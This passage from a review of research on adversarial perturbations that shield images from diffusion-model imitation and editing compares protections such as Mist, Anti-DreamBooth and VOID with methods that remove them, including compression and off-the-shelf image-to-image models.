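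A computed perturbation affects a classifier far more than random noise of the same size does, whereas any noise may be enough to produce the effect on prompt matching. That supports the explanation, but Tang and colleagues tested noise only on the captioned photographs, so the test doesn't show whether noise also explains the results for paintings.

Their test covers only one model from 2022 and only editing without fine-tuning, whereas artists mainly use Mist and Glaze against imitators who train a model on their work. Redrawing a Baroque painting in another style doesn't test whether someone can learn the painter's own style. The scores also don't measure how much of the original picture survives. If a photograph of a girl becomes a picture of two cats, the edit matches its prompt perfectly but may do the girl little harm, because it no longer shows her. Their main text doesn't specify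 which PhotoGuard attack they used. If it was the encoder attack, Salman and colleagues had already expected the edits to match their prompts well.

### How well protection survives after publication

An attacker who perturbs an image to fool a classifier can usually study the classifier first, but an owner who perturbs a picture to protect it from an image generator has to publish it before anyone tries to edit it. Someone who wants to edit the picture can then compress it, find another copy or wait for a better model. The owner can't update copies that other people have already saved.

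Ordinary JPEG compression removed most of Anti-DreamBooth's effect on face detection. The detection failure rate fell from 63% to 19% at the mildest of four compression settings, and to between 8% and 11% at the others, compared with 7% for unprotected photographs. Le and colleagues say compression only slightly weakens the protection, because a general image-quality score stayed poor. But compression itself can worsen that score, and they give no result for compressed unprotected photographs.

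Unprotected copies also weaken the protection. When one of the four training photographs was clean, the face detector failed on 50% of the generated pictures. With two clean photographs it failed on 29%, and with three on 8%. *BlurGuard* (2025) points out that a single clean copy defeats the protection against editing, since the editor can use that copy instead.

### A newer protection that targets the encoder's uncertainty

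Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VOID*, argue that earlier protections fail because the model treats them as noise and removes them. They point out that adding noise to the latent code shrinks the perturbation's share of it. At a time step often used for strong edits, only about a fifth of the perturbation's original strength remains. However, the factor that shrinks the perturbation, $\sqrt{a_s}$, also multiplies the picture's own code, so the perturbation doesn't become weaker relative to the picture. The shrinking alone therefore can't explain why the person reappears and the perturbation doesn't. The model must also be better at reconstructing faces and objects than perturbations, which is plausible given what it was trained on.

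VOID makes use of a detail of the encoder. For each entry of the latent code, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, then draws the entry at random around the mean. Qiu and colleagues found that the spread is about eight times as sensitive as the mean to changes in the image. They look for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \lambda \sum_i \sigma_i(x+\delta) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,\epsilon_0}\Big[\text{sd}\big(\hat{\epsilon}_\theta(h_s, s, \text{prompt}) - \hat{\epsilon}_\theta(h_s, s, \text{no prompt})\big)\Big]$$

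The first term makes the latent code as random as possible. The second reduces the difference between the network's predictions with and without a prompt, which the model uses to steer the picture. Here $\text{sd}$ is the standard deviation over the entries of that difference, and $\lambda$ is a weight. VOID alters only the half of the image where a model of human vision predicts that people are least likely to notice changes.

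Qiu and colleagues compared VOID with 24 other protections, and every protection had a budget of 8/255. The table gives averages over five collections of images and six ways of imitating or editing them. Smooth was the strongest earlier protection on average.

| Protection | FID, fine-tuning | FID, editing | Average FID | Prompt match (CLIP-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 22 | 6 | 14 | 27.85 |
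| PhotoGuard | 32 | 23 | 28 | 28.11 |
| AdvDM | 53 | 40 | 47 | 28.13 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 69 | 66 | 68 | 27.36 |
| Mist | 143 | 48 | 96 | 25.96 |
| Smooth | 66 | 161 | 113 | 27.09 |
| VOID | 405 | 326 | 365 | 19.45 |

The 2023 protections disrupt the output more than random noise does, but most of them hardly affect how well it matches the prompt. PhotoGuard and AdvDM even score slightly higher than random noise on prompt match, which fits Tang and colleagues' results. VOID leads by a wide margin on both measures, and its example outputs look like pure noise.

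VOID's protection also withstood countermeasures better than Smooth's in their tests. They tried eight, including compression, smoothing and published purification methods, on one collection of images. VOID's FID stayed above 113 in every case, while Smooth's fell as low as 5. VOID was much less effective on newer editing models that it wasn't computed on. Its FID was 105 on FLUX.1 Kontext and 87 on FLUX.2 Klein, still several times Smooth's 28 and 20. On these models, the pictures had distorted content and wrong colours instead of dissolving into noise.

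The developers ran these tests themselves, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the protection isn't absolute and that future attacks may weaken it. Classifier defences have a long record of doing well in their creators' tests and badly in later ones, so the gains need independent confirmation.

### Removing protection with ordinary image models

In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose models that redraw a picture from an instruction can remove protective perturbations without being adjusted for any particular protection. Newer and larger models usually removed more than older ones. This is a problem for image owners, because people will be able to use later models on pictures published today.

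Most of the eight case studies by Pleimling and colleagues concern watermarks and other kinds of protection. In the one closest to the methods here, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist, then used an image classifier to identify the style of the generated pictures.

| Training pictures | Van Gogh ranked first | Van Gogh among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Protected with Mist | 0.0% | 1.3% |
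| After a removal method designed for such protections | 0.7% | 48.2% |
| After an ordinary image-to-image model | 4.1% | 74.6% |

The top-three figure suggests most of the protection was gone. The first-place figure suggests the style was still hard to recognise, but the comparison has no row for unprotected paintings, so 4.1% might be close to the best an imitator could get. Because the comparison covers only 19 paintings by one artist, the exact percentages matter less than the large difference between the first and last rows.

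Pleimling and colleagues also asked 15 people to compare pictures of cats generated after Textual Inversion. When a commercial image model had processed the protected photographs, participants said more than 80% of the time that pictures learned from them fitted the idea of a cat better than pictures learned from clean photographs. There was no significant difference between pictures learned from clean photographs and those learned from unprocessed protected ones. Mist may therefore have done little in that setting even before the processing, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

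Pleimling and colleagues tried building the removal into the search for a perturbation for two other protections, but it didn't help much. For one that guards faces against manipulation, only 17% of a small set of images stayed protected after removal. For the other, which lets owners trace the use of their pictures in training, detection still fell from 99% to zero. They didn't run this experiment for Mist or the other protections described here, and they didn't test VOID at all. Whether VOID would survive removal is an open question, especially since its protection was weakest on the FLUX models, the family used to remove Mist.

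### Returning to a classifier

Commercial image editors usually check a picture before editing it and refuse if it seems to break their rules. *MIRAGE* (2026) perturbs pictures so that these moderation classifiers flag them. The editor then refuses to edit the picture, whatever the prompt, so the perturbation doesn't have to survive the diffusion process. *MIRAGE* reports success rates above 88% on several closed commercial editors.

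This again involves a decision boundary, since the editor either refuses the picture or accepts it. It also has the usual weaknesses of attacks on classifiers. A company can retrain its moderation classifier, perhaps on perturbed pictures, and the protection does nothing against someone who runs an open model without such a check. The editor could also refuse owners who want to edit their own published pictures.
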